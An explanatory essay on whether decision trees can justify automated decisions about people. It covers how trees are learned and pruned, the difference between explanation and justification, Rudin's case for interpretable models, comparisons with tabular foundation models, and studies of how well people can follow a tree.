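# Decision trees as justifications for automated decisions about people

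## How a decision tree is built and read

A decision tree is a model that reaches an outcome through a sequence of questions about a case, where each answer determines the next question. Since the 1960s, researchers have written programs that build these trees from past records. Organisations use them to sort patients by risk, benefit claimants by entitlement, and loan applicants by their chance of defaulting.

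An early example comes from consumer credit. American Express UK used a statistical score to accept clearly good applicants and reject clearly bad ones, leaving a borderline 10 to 15 percent for loan officers to decide. *Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction* (Langley and Simon, 1995) reports that the officers were right no more than half the time about which of these people would default. Donald Michie and his colleagues then trained a decision tree on 1,014 past cases. It had about 20 nodes, used ten of the 18 recorded facts, and predicted 70 percent of the borderline cases correctly. The project took less than a week, and the company started using the tree immediately. The company also liked that staff could use the rules to explain decisions to applicants.

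An explanation of that kind shows an applicant how the decision was made. Whether it also justifies the decision, by showing that the refusal was right or at least permissible, depends partly on what a tree contains and where its questions come from.

### A small loan tree

Each question in a decision tree tests one feature, which is a recorded fact about the case. Some questions test a category (does the applicant have arrears?) and others compare a number with a threshold (has the applicant held the job for at least two years?). The first question is the root. The questions end at a leaf, which holds the outcome and, in a tree learned from data, the training records that reached it. A branch is the full sequence of conditions from the root to one leaf. Much of the literature calls this a "path" and uses "branch" only for a single fork.

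Take a lender that records three yes/no facts: whether income is adequate, whether the applicant has arrears on earlier debts, and whether the applicant has been in the same job for two years or more. The root asks about income. If income is adequate, the next question is about arrears, and an applicant with none gets the loan; for an applicant with arrears, the job decides. If income is low, the job question comes second, and less than two years means refusal; for the rest, arrears decide. To turn a branch into a rule, one reads its conditions as the IF and its leaf as the THEN:

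1. IF income is adequate AND there are no arrears, THEN approve.
2. IF income is adequate AND there are arrears AND the job has lasted two years or more, THEN approve.
3. IF income is adequate AND there are arrears AND the job has lasted under two years, THEN refuse.
4. IF income is low AND the job has lasted under two years, THEN refuse.
5. IF income is low AND the job has lasted two years or more AND there are no arrears, THEN approve.
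6. IF income is low AND the job has lasted two years or more AND there are arrears, THEN refuse.

Exactly one of these rules fits each applicant, because every applicant has exactly one answer to each question. Three yes/no facts allow eight kinds of applicant, so a short table can show the tree's decision for all of them.

| Case | Income | Arrears | Time in job | Branch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
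| A | Adequate | None | Two years or more | 1 | Approve |
| B | Adequate | None | Under two years | 1 | Approve |
| C | Adequate | Some | Two years or more | 2 | Approve |
| D | Adequate | Some | Under two years | 3 | Refuse |
| E | Low | None | Two years or more | 5 | Approve |
| F | Low | None | Under two years | 4 | Refuse |
| G | Low | Some | Two years or more | 6 | Refuse |
| H | Low | Some | Under two years | 4 | Refuse |

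Branches 1 and 4 end after two questions, so each covers two kinds of applicant. Applicants on branch 1 are not asked about their job, and those on branch 4 are not asked about arrears. The refusals are at three separate leaves. That hardly matters in a tree this size, but *Top 10 algorithms in data mining* (Wu, Kumar and colleagues, 2008) gives this scattering of one outcome across the tree as a reason why complex trees can be hard to understand.

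### Growing a tree from past records

Two programs, CART and C4.5, set the pattern for learning trees. CART comes from the 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees* by Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone. Ross Quinlan developed C4.5 from his earlier program ID3. CART is still in everyday use, and the scikit-learn software library runs an optimised version of it, according to the library's *Decision Trees* documentation. Both programs start with all the training records in one group at the root. They try every available question, keep the one that best separates the outcomes, divide the records by their answers, and repeat this within each new group.

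To rank the questions, a program needs a measure of how mixed a group is. CART uses the Gini impurity. For a group in which a share $p$ of the borrowers defaulted and the rest repaid,

$$G = 1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2.$$

Gini impurity is the chance that two records drawn at random from a group (putting the first back before drawing the second) have different outcomes. It is 0 when everyone in the group has the same outcome and, with two possible outcomes, peaks at 0.5 when the group is evenly split.

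Suppose the lender has records of 100 past borrowers, of whom 40 defaulted. The impurity at the root is $1 - 0.4^2 - 0.6^2 = 0.48$. Now split them on arrears. Fifty had arrears, and 30 of those defaulted; fifty had none, and 10 of those defaulted. The first group has an impurity of 0.48 and the second 0.32. Each holds half of the records, so the weighted impurity after the split is

$$0.5 \times 0.48 + 0.5 \times 0.32 = 0.40,$$

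and the gain is 0.08. The group with arrears is exactly as mixed as the full file was (60 to 40 where the file was 40 to 60), so the whole gain comes from the borrowers without arrears.

The program does the same calculation for income, job and every other feature, then splits on the feature with the largest gain. This procedure puts income at the root, as in the loan tree, only if income's gain on the lender's records is at least as large as that of arrears.

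Impurity is a better guide to choosing a split than the number of wrong predictions, because an error count does not show whether a split yields a pure group. The arrears split leaves 30 wrong predictions, for the 20 borrowers who had arrears and repaid and the 10 who had none and defaulted. Suppose another question picks out 30 borrowers who all repaid, leaving all 40 defaulters in a group of 70. That split also leaves 30 wrong predictions, but its weighted impurity is about 0.34, lower than the arrears split's 0.40. The 30 borrowers need no further questions, so later questions can be used to divide the other 70. The American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* gives this reason for using impurity in its account of Breiman's method, since splits that yield a pure group often lead to better trees in the long run.

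For a numerical feature, the program also has to find a threshold. Only cuts between values in the records can make a difference, so the number of candidate questions is at most the number of records times the number of features. For a file the size of American Express UK's, that is about 18,000 questions at the root, which is little work for a computer. When "two years" appears in a learned tree, it is usually because that cut separated past defaulters from past repayers better than the other available cuts. The exception is a cut-off that somebody fixed before training, as must have happened in the loan tree, where income reaches the program already sorted into "adequate" and "low".

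The procedure is greedy, meaning that it chooses the best available question at each step and never revises that choice. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, considered generating every tree that fits the records and keeping the simplest, but judged this feasible only for small tasks. He conceded that his own method might overlook a better tree. Programs that search for the best tree of a given size now exist, and van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees*, report that a recent one can handle hundreds of thousands of records.

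C4.5 follows the same plan but scores questions differently. It measures how much information a question provides about the outcome, and by default divides that by the information in the answers themselves. The division matters because C4.5 allows questions with more than two answers. Quinlan showed that a feature with random values, nearly all of them different, would get the highest possible raw score. An account number would too, because it splits the file into pure groups of one, even though it predicts nothing about the next applicant.

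### Stopping, pruning and labelling

A program that keeps splitting until every leaf is pure will fit chance features of its records as well as real patterns, which is called overfitting. Wu and colleagues report that, on a set of 20,000 records for recognising letters, C4.5 made errors on 4% of the records it had learned from and 11.7% of the records held back for testing.

Stopping early looks like the obvious cure, for instance by rejecting any split that gains less than some minimum. The trouble is that a useless-looking split can prepare a very good one. Suppose borrowers default exactly when they have one of two facts on their record but not both. If all four combinations are equally common, neither question gains anything by itself, while the two together sort everyone perfectly. Breiman and his colleagues therefore let the tree grow to its full size and then pruned it, replacing whole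 groups of questions with single leaves. They scored each candidate tree $T$ by

$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha\,|T|,$$

where $R(T)$ is the tree's error rate on the training records, $|T|$ is its number of leaves and $\alpha$ is a price per leaf. A final question that saves one error in every hundred records survives if the price is below 0.01 and goes if it is above. To set the price, CART divides the records into about ten parts, grows trees on nine of them and tests on the tenth, taking each part in turn.

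C4.5 prunes a tree using a pessimistic upper estimate of each leaf's error rate instead of the observed rate. The estimate exceeds the observed rate by more when a leaf holds few records. With the default setting, it is about 21% for a leaf with six records and no errors, and 1.4% for a leaf with a hundred records and no errors.

After pruning, most leaves contain records with different outcomes. The simplest way to label a leaf is by its majority outcome, and the software can also report the share of each outcome among the training records there. But the majority is the right choice only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In a study of heart attack patients, Breiman and his colleagues treated missing a patient at risk as 8/3 times as bad as a false alarm, so a leaf was labelled "at risk" if more than 27% of its patients died. Similarly, a lender who thinks one default is as costly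 as losing five good customers should refuse applicants in any leaf where more than one borrower in six defaulted. The group without arrears, with 10 defaults in 50, would then switch from approval to refusal without any change in the records. The THEN part of a rule therefore depends on a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is, which the branch does not show.

The IF part can change too. C4.5 can turn its tree into a list of rules, a method that goes back to Quinlan (1987), *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees*. The program copies each branch of the unpruned tree as a rule, then discards conditions until it can't lower the rule's pessimistic error rate any further. It drops a condition when the past records suggest that the rule predicts better without it, but this may change the outcome for some applicants. Shortened rules can also overlap, so C4.5 puts them in order,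 applies the first one that matches, and adds a default outcome for cases that match none. The list usually has far fewer rules than the pruned tree has leaves, and Quinlan found that it usually classified new cases more accurately than the tree it came from. However, a single rule is harder to interpret than a branch of a tree, because it applies only if no earlier rule does, while a branch can be read on its own.

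### Tree ensembles

Many systems that people call "tree-based" are tree ensembles, models that combine the outputs of hundreds of trees. In a random forest, the program grows each tree on a random sample of the records, with a random choice of features. In boosting, it grows the trees one after another and gives more weight each time to the records that the earlier trees got wrong. Ensembles usually predict better than a single tree (Wu and colleagues describe the improvement from boosting as often dramatic), and they are less sensitive to small changes in the data.

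In a forest of 500 trees, an applicant follows 500 branches, one in each tree. Some end in approval and some in refusal, and the outcome depends on how they add up. Each branch is still readable, but none is the rule that decided the case, as it would be in a single tree. A few voting trees can be merged into one tree that always gives the same outcome as the vote, but Wu and colleagues warn that the merged tree is very complex, which undermines the purpose of merging them.

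### Flowcharts written by officials

Some decision trees are built without training records. The US Social Security Administration's *Evaluation of disability in general* (2025) sets out five questions, asked in a fixed order, to decide whether a claimant is disabled. A claimant who is doing substantial paid work is not disabled, whatever their medical condition. Nor is one without a severe impairment that lasts long enough. A claimant whose impairment matches or equals one on an official list is disabled. For everyone else, officials assess what the person can still do and ask whether they could do their past work and, if not, whether they could adjust to other work. A claimant who can do either is not disabled, and one who can do neither is disabled. Apart from a shortcut for claimants whose work history is unclear, the tree has five questions and six leaves, and when written out it looks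 much like the loan tree.

Each step of the disability test comes from a regulation that officials wrote for reasons a claimant can look up and dispute, whereas a split in a learned tree comes from a calculation on past cases. Learning from records became attractive because it spares people the work of writing rules. Quinlan estimated that interviewing an expert usually yields a few rules a day, while a complex system might need hundreds or thousands. But a learned tree depends on the records it was learned from. Langley and Simon describe a Slovenian steelworks that built a tree from its expert chemist's decisions about the emulsion that cooled its rolling mill. The tree stopped working well after the plant changed the emulsion and its supplier.

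The distinction between learned and hand-written rules also matters in European law. According to Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), recital 12 of the EU's AI Act indicates that the term "AI system" should not cover systems based on rules defined solely by people. On that reading, the Act can cover a learned loan tree but not a hand-written flowchart with the same six branches. However, Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) describes the recital as contradictory on whether human-written rules count, and argues that the European Commission's guidelines on the definition made the contradiction worse.

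## Why trees are preferred for decisions about individuals

A lender or a benefits office can use a decision tree to show each person the few conditions that led to their outcome, whether officials wrote the tree or a program learned it. Leo Breiman, who co-developed the CART method, graded trees A+ for interpretability. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) describes them as a favoured choice in healthcare, finance and manufacturing, where understanding a prediction often matters as much as its accuracy. But someone who is refused may want to know both how the decision was reached and whether it was right.

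### Interpretability, explanation and justification

Applicant F in the loan table has a low income, has no arrears and has been in the same job for under two years. That puts F on branch 4, which ends in refusal. The tree is an interpretable model because anyone can work out the refusal from the tree itself. If the lender writes to F that it refused the loan because of a low income and a short time in the job, the letter is an explanation. To give a justification, the lender would have to show that it was right, or at least entitled, to refuse someone for those reasons.

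A lender can have one of these without the others. It might use a readable tree and send F a letter with no reasons in it. A human loan officer can explain a refusal even though nobody can inspect the officer's brain. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) makes this point about human decisions generally. In *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Leblanc and Germain (2024) make a similar distinction between interpretability, which is a property of a model, and explanation methods, which extract information from one.

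Leblanc and Germain also distinguish two senses of "why?", which can mean "how did this come about?" or "what justifies this?" Suppose a model uses the age of a roof to predict the price of a house. The causal answer describes how training led the model to use the roof's age. The justificatory answer is that an old roof will soon need replacing, which lowers the house's value. A learned tree supplies only the causal answer, a calculation on past records. It doesn't show that a short time in the job is a fair ground for refusal, so that has to be argued separately.

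Writers disagree about whether a justification must contain a true explanation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made. By that definition, a lender could refuse F because of a postcode and then justify the refusal by pointing to F's low income. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which deals with reason-giving in law, treats the explanation as part of the justification, so the decision-maker states the factors that led to the outcome and then shows that the outcome was right and just. The legal definition suits decisions about people better, because if the postcode caused the refusal, F could prove that the income figure was wrong and the lender would still refuse.

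### What it takes to understand a tree

People also mean different things when they call a model interpretable. Lipton distinguishes understanding the whole model, understanding its parts and understanding its training.

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The loan tree easily meets this standard. As trees get larger, the number of rules grows much faster than the length of any one rule, so a tree with ten questions on every branch has 1,024 branches. An applicant can follow their own branch in a minute, but an auditor checking how the tree treats everybody must read all 1,024 rules. Lipton concludes that trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Leblanc and Germain likewise reject the idea that each type of model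 has a fixed degree of interpretability.

Lipton uses the term "decomposability" to mean that each part of a model can be understood. Decision trees do well by this standard because each question can usually be put in plain words, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is above 150. This works only if the features mean something to the reader. If a lender's tree asked whether the credit bureau's score was above 620, the question would look simple, but the score would be the output of another model that the applicant cannot see.

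Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model is trained. Lipton gives the example of linear models, whose training can be proved to reach a single best solution. There is no such proof for CART and C4.5, because they choose each question without considering the ones that follow. But anyone who has the records can repeat their calculations, as with the earlier split on arrears.

The explanation a person needs depends on their question. An applicant who was refused a loan mostly needs a short branch with meaningful conditions. Someone checking whether the lender treats similar people alike needs the whole tree, and someone who wants to know why the cut-off is two years has to look at how the tree was trained.

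### From a readable rule to a justified decision

People who offer a branch as the justification for a decision rarely spell out the argument. It needs five premises:

1. People can follow the tree.
2. The branch states the conditions that produced the outcome.
3. The tree is not an arbitrary pick among rivals.
4. The tree that people see is the rule that actually decided.
5. Those conditions are a good reason for treating the person in this way.

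If all five hold, F's refusal is justified and F can see why. But any one of them can fail while the rest hold. The tree might have hundreds of leaves. The branch might include a condition that made no difference to F's outcome. Another tree that fits the lender's records equally well might have approved F. The lender might have decided with an ensemble and drawn the tree afterwards as an illustration. Or the account might be accurate, but a short time in a job might be a poor reason to refuse someone who has never missed a payment.

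An applicant who is refused credit has an accurate explanation if they can follow the tree, the branch gives the real conditions for the refusal, and the tree actually made the decision. A justification also needs a reason for using this tree instead of an equally good one, and a reason for treating a low income and a short time in a job as fair grounds for refusal. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, cites European guidance on this second kind of reason, under which a lender should say which categories of data it uses and why it considers them pertinent.

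### Checking, correcting and contesting

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objects to making decisions with a black box, meaning a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret, and then using a second model to explain it. She argues that the second model cannot match the first in every case. An interpretable model doesn't need a second model to explain it.

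One of these is to check the inputs. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, takes more than 130 of them. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, Rudin notes, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. For exactly 130 entries with independent errors, the share is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73.$$

It is about 3% for the three facts in the loan tree, and the applicant can check all three. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes determined bail decisions.

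A tree also shows how correcting a record would change the decision, so nobody has to guess how heavily the mistaken entry counted. Applicant D has an adequate income, arrears and a job of under two years, and is refused under branch 3. If the arrears turn out to belong to somebody else with the same name, D's record becomes the same as B's and D is approved.

Readers can also see what a transparent model leaves out. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to combine the seriousness with the score themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. If the model were transparent, they could see the omission and decide what to do about it.

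A decision tree sometimes includes a condition that it should not. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk. A doctor who finds "has asthma" on a branch that ends in "low risk" can object before anyone relies on the tree.

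Rudin also argues from her work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, where a readable model led to a more accurate one. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by reading the results to find and fix errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose.

Contesting a decision is harder. Lipton writes that an explanation can support a challenge only if it makes claims that could turn out to be false and there is a way to change the decision if they do. A branch meets the first requirement well because F can disprove "under two years in the job" with an employment contract. The lender can then run the case again. But F can dispute only the facts this way. If both facts are correct and F thinks they are bad grounds for refusing a loan, the branch gives no further reason that F could dispute.

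These advantages depend on disclosure as much as on the model's form. According to Rudin, the documentation of COMPAS suggests that the model would count as interpretable if its owner published it. If a lender keeps its decision tree secret, its applicants can check no more of the model than people scored by COMPAS can.

### Readable models that match complicated ones

These benefits would count for less if readable models made far more mistakes. Rudin thinks simple and complicated models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, which would include a loan file but not a photograph. Many researchers assume that readable models do make far more mistakes, and Leblanc and Germain reproduce eight charts from the literature that show interpretability falling as accuracy rises. Rudin points out that one such chart, from the US defence research agency DARPA, has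 no units on its axes and is not based on data.

Her main example is a set of rules that a program called CORELS produced from records in Broward County, Florida, to perform the same task as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else they predict no arrest. This is a rule list, which works like a decision tree in which each rule either gives a prediction or passes the case to the next rule. Reordering these three rules would not change the outcomes because all three predict an arrest, though order can matter in other rule lists.

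On the Broward County data, the CORELS list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions for both outcomes. A court could therefore replace more than 130 inputs with age, sex and the number of earlier offences and lose almost no accuracy. This is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about readable models in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than with a learning algorithm. For the wider claim, Rudin cites two other studies of reoffending, which found standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones about equally accurate. Accuracy also does little to justify a decision. "Aged 19 and male" may predict arrest as well as a commercial product does, but a judge would still need a reason to hold someone in jail for it.

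In the second example, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a public challenge in 2018 in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on FICO's data. A team that included Rudin submitted a model that needed no separate explanation and won the FICO Recognition Prize. The organisers had not asked for an interpretable model because they had not expected that anyone could build an accurate one.

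The winning model was an additive model, not a tree. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature and decides by the total. An applicant could see how much their arrears had added to their risk, but no branch or IF-THEN rule would settle the case. The result therefore supports interpretable models in general, but it does not show that a single tree would have done as well on FICO's data.

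### Optimal sparse trees

Trees' reputation for poor accuracy comes partly from how CART and C4.5 build them. Rudin writes that because these programs never revise a question, they might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. Newer programs search for the best possible tree. Two of them, Optimal Sparse Decision Trees (OSDT) and its successor GOSDT (the G is for "generalised"), look for the tree with the lowest score on the measure CART uses for pruning, which is the error rate on the training records plus a penalty for each leaf. CART applies this measure only to trees it can make by cutting back the one it has already grown, whereas an optimal method has to consider every tree the available questions allow.

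In the earlier file of 100 borrowers, a tree with a single leaf that approves everyone makes 40 errors, and a tree that splits once on arrears makes 30. If each leaf adds a penalty of 0.01 to the error rate, the first tree scores 0.41 and the second 0.32. Lower scores are better, so the program would keep the split. With a penalty of 0.11 per leaf, the scores are 0.51 and 0.52, and the program would drop it.

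No computer could score all possible trees one by one, so these programs rule out most of them in bulk. Suppose each leaf adds 0.05 to a tree's score and a group contains four errors in the file of 100. Another question in that group would add at least 0.05 to the score and remove at most 0.04 by correcting the errors, so the program can discard all trees that divide the group further without building them. It also stores its solution for each group of records and reuses it when another sequence of questions leads to the same group.

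An exhaustive search also finds patterns that a greedy search can miss, such as the earlier pair of facts that predict default only in combination. Asking about both facts gives a tree with four leaves and no errors. A single leaf is wrong about half of the borrowers, so the four-leaf tree scores better whenever the penalty per leaf is less than one sixth.

Counting errors ignores how they are spread across the leaves, and a finished tree has no further questions to divide a mixed group. If a leaf holds four people and two errors, the outcome for those four is no better than a coin toss. Van der Linden and colleagues devised new scores that penalise such evenly divided leaves, and found that on smaller datasets these scores led to better predictions than counting errors.

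The same researchers compared optimal and greedy trees on 165 real and synthetic datasets. At equal depth, up to four questions per branch, the optimal trees were 1 to 2% more accurate on new cases and, contrary to an old worry, did not overfit more. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven interpretable methods on 79 datasets with two possible outcomes, and found that ordinary trees did slightly better than GOSDT's. But the ordinary trees could grow to six questions per branch, and GOSDT's trees had far fewer nodes. Together, the two studies suggest that a full search can give slightly more accuracy at the same size, or a much smaller tree at nearly the same accuracy. The smaller tree is probably the greater benefit for an organisation that has to explain its decisions.

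Searching for an optimal tree takes much longer than training an ordinary one. In Billa and colleagues' tests, GOSDT took about 100 times as long. The running time of such searches rises exponentially with the number of features and the size of the tree, and for most of the programs, someone must first divide numerical features into ranges. Upadhya and Cohen describe newer methods that produce a nearly optimal tree in less time. One of them, SPLIT, runs faster than GOSDT because it limits how far ahead it looks.

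Their own method changes the questions instead. A single question can split a feature at several points, for example sending very young and very old applicants one way and everyone else the other. On a small artificial dataset, this reduced a tree from six questions to two. The reader has fewer questions to follow but must interpret a curve for each one.

### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

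Whether someone defaults or commits another offence depends partly on events after the decision, such as a redundancy or an illness. No model can predict these from the application form, and the more they affect the outcome, the less a complicated model can improve on a simple one.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose a model would be wrong about a share $e$ of borrowers if chance played no part, and that chance then reverses the outcome for a random share $\rho$ of them. The model is now wrong about the borrowers it had right whose outcomes flipped, and about those it had wrong whose outcomes did not. Its measured error is

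$$\rho(1 - e) + (1 - \rho)e = \rho + (1 - 2\rho)e.$$

Any difference between two models' error rates is therefore multiplied by $1 - 2\rho$. Suppose that, without noise, a large tree would be wrong about 5% of borrowers and a small tree about 10%. If chance reverses 30% of outcomes ($\rho = 0.3$), their error rates become 32% and 34%, so the large tree's lead shrinks from five points to two. The penalty for each leaf stays the same. If the large tree has three more leaves, at 0.01 each, it scores better than the small tree without the noise but worse with it.

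Noise also makes fine distinctions harder to learn, because it takes more records to tell a real difference between two groups from an accidental one. This uncertainty can leave many different models almost equally accurate, and such a collection of models is called a Rashomon set. Rudin hypothesizes that at least one of these many models is likely to be simple enough to read, which would explain why accurate interpretable models turn up in so many fields.

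What looks like chance, though, may only be missing information. A lender that knows only an applicant's income, arrears and time in the job cannot predict the loss of a second earner's wage. With a year of bank transactions, the lender could predict some of these losses, and a model that combines hundreds of weak signals could again be more accurate than a single tree.

### Where complicated models are ahead

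Some authors still defend the idea of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which Rudin calls a myth. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write that trees and rule sets often have modest or relatively low accuracy on complex tasks but compete well on simpler ones. Tests on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns like a loan file, give some idea of how large the difference is in practice.

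In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. When they tuned each model in the usual way, boosted trees performed best. When they also combined several tuned versions of each model, neural networks overtook boosted trees. Tabular foundation models, a newer type, performed best on smaller datasets. The comparison included forests, boosted trees and an additive model, but no single decision tree.

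A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on a vast number of tables, many of them artificial. A lender can use it without training anything. The model takes all the lender's records of past borrowers and the applicant's record as input, and outputs the probability that the applicant will default. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results, and their lead was largest where there were few records or defaults were rare.

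Methods that fit sparse trees by counting errors can handle rare defaults poorly. If 3% of borrowers default and each leaf adds a penalty of 0.01 to the error rate, a one-leaf tree that approves everyone scores 0.04, the same as a four-leaf tree that makes no mistakes. Billa and colleagues found that GOSDT's performance was sensitive to how evenly the two outcomes were balanced. A lender can reduce the problem by choosing a score that gives defaulters and repayers equal weight as groups, which some optimal tree methods allow.

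Foundation models have since improved further. Prior Labs' report on its latest model, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), ranks the model first among 89 methods on TabArena. It beat the best method that was not a foundation model in 96% of comparisons. However, it has 220 million parameters and, unlike a decision tree, no branch that could be shown to an applicant to explain a decision.

TabArena's original datasets suit a random division into training and test cases, whereas a lender learns from past borrowers to predict future ones. On BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes tests of this kind, Prior Labs found that carefully tuned combinations of neural networks still did best when the test cases came from a later period or a new group, such as a different hospital. TabPFN-3.5 matched its best rival on datasets with no more than 100,000 rows. These results do little to support the use of trees, since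 the leading models are no easier to read than TabPFN-3.5.

Rudin's claim about structured data therefore needs narrowing. She was comparing simple models with the forests, boosted trees and neural networks of 2018, and on loan data the best average results now come from models that nobody can follow. It is much less certain how much accuracy a lender would lose by using a small tree, because a method that is more accurate in 96% of comparisons might be ahead by ten percentage points or by a tenth of one. Billa and colleagues compared single trees only with other interpretable methods. An additive model called the Explainable Boosting Machine had a slight lead, and most of the others, including trees, were hard to tell apart. A lender that wants a readable model might do better with an additive one, as in the FICO challenge, but would then have no single rule to show.

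The size of the accuracy loss matters for justification as well as for profit. For a lender that decides 100,000 applications a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more wrong decisions. Some applicants get loans they cannot repay, and others get a readable explanation for being refused loans they would have repaid. A lender that accepts more of these mistakes for the sake of readability owes those applicants a reason for the choice. This problem does not arise in the same way for a flowchart like the Social Security Administration's disability test, which sets the terms of entitlement rather than predicting an outcome.

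Rudin proposes two policies for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Either way, someone would have to measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model for that particular decision. A ranking across dozens of unrelated datasets cannot show this.

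## Whether people can follow a tree

The argument that a readable branch justifies a decision depends on people being able to follow the tree. Researchers have tested this by showing people trees and asking questions about them, and the results vary greatly with the question. People who can trace one case from the root to a leaf may be unable to predict what the tree would do with a different case, and those who can do both may still not notice when the tree is wrong.

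### Tracing one case

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, gave 69 people small trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals, fish and insects. They chose animals because everyone knows the basic facts about them, so nobody would have an advantage from knowing more. The 11 trees had between three and 11 leaves. The participants were data-mining researchers, other computing specialists, and students who had taken at least an introductory course in data mining.

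In the easiest task, participants read ten facts about an animal and followed the tree to find its class. They answered correctly 97.6% of the time and took about 18 seconds per question. Applicant F does the same thing when checking the refusal against branch 4. But F would probably not get the help the participants had. Before each task, they read instructions with an example and had to answer a practice question correctly.

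An error rate of 2.4% hardly matters to a person tracing a single case. It matters more to an auditor who traces many. If mistakes are independent, the chance of tracing 30 cases without making one is

$$0.976^{30} \approx 0.48.$$

People slowed down mainly when they had to read further into the tree. Piltaver and colleagues call this the question depth, meaning the depth of the deepest leaf a person needs to answer the question. When they increased it in the tracing task, participants took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated the question harder in 16, but made no more mistakes. Extra leaves elsewhere slowed people only when the answer lay deep in the tree or the tree's questions had more than two answers. F's branch has only two yes/no questions, so F should be able to trace it about as quickly in a ten-leaf tree as in the six-leaf loan tree.

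### Predicting what the tree will do

An applicant who wants to contest a refusal often needs to know what the tree would do if one fact were different. Friedler, Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a defence lawyer who wants to know whether a client would have received a different risk score if the client were of another race. The researchers asked 1,000 online participants to work out by hand what a model would output for one case, and then for a slightly changed version of that case.

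The participants did better with decision trees and logistic regression than with small neural networks. (Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability.) Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison depends partly on presentation. They drew the tree as a flowchart but had to present the network as several pages of sums.

Friedler and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model. Each question in a tree adds three operations: looking up the fact, checking whether the branch has ended, and choosing which way to go. A case takes 17 operations if it reaches its leaf after five questions, and 32 if it does so after ten. As the count rose, people took longer and became less accurate on the two questions they were asked, combined. Piltaver and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy when people traced a single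 case. But their branches had at most seven questions, and their participants knew what the features meant, whereas Friedler and colleagues used artificial numbers labelled with letters.

Fifty-two of the 69 people in the animal experiment went on to harder tasks. In one, they had to say which facts about an animal would have to change for the tree to put it in a different class, which would have to stay the same and which were irrelevant. They answered 87.7% of these questions correctly. The data-mining experts got 96% right and the students 83%, a much larger gap than in the tracing task.

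The loan tree shows why this is harder. To check the refusal, F reads two questions, about income and time in the job. To find out whether two years in the job would have been enough, F has to go back to the job question, follow the other answer and read a third question about arrears. F has no arrears, so two years would have been enough. A higher income would also lead to approval, but by a different route that F has to read separately.

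In another task, participants judged whether a general statement agreed with the tree. A lender's auditor, for example, might check that everyone with a low income and arrears gets a refusal. That is true of the loan tree, but to confirm it the auditor has to read branches 4 and 6 and see that branch 4 covers people with arrears even though it doesn't mention them. Participants answered 96% of such questions correctly, and students did as well as experts. Participants were slower and less accurate when the statement contained a negation. Negation made more difference than a deeper question or a larger tree, so the auditor should find "everyone with a low income and arrears gets a refusal" easier to check than "no one with a low income and arrears gets a loan".

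### Tables, trees and lists of rules

A lender can present the same decisions in several formats. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared decision tables, trees, ordinary IF-THEN rules and "oblique" rules, in which one condition combines several features in a formula. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with the other formats, and most voted for tables as the easiest to use.

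The earlier table of eight loan applicants is a simple decision table. F can find the row with the right three facts and read the outcome without following a sequence of questions. This advantage may not last as the number of facts grows, because each new yes/no fact doubles the number of rows in a table that lists every combination. With ten facts, the table has 1,024 rows unless someone merges rows, while a tree can use all ten facts and have as few as 11 leaves.

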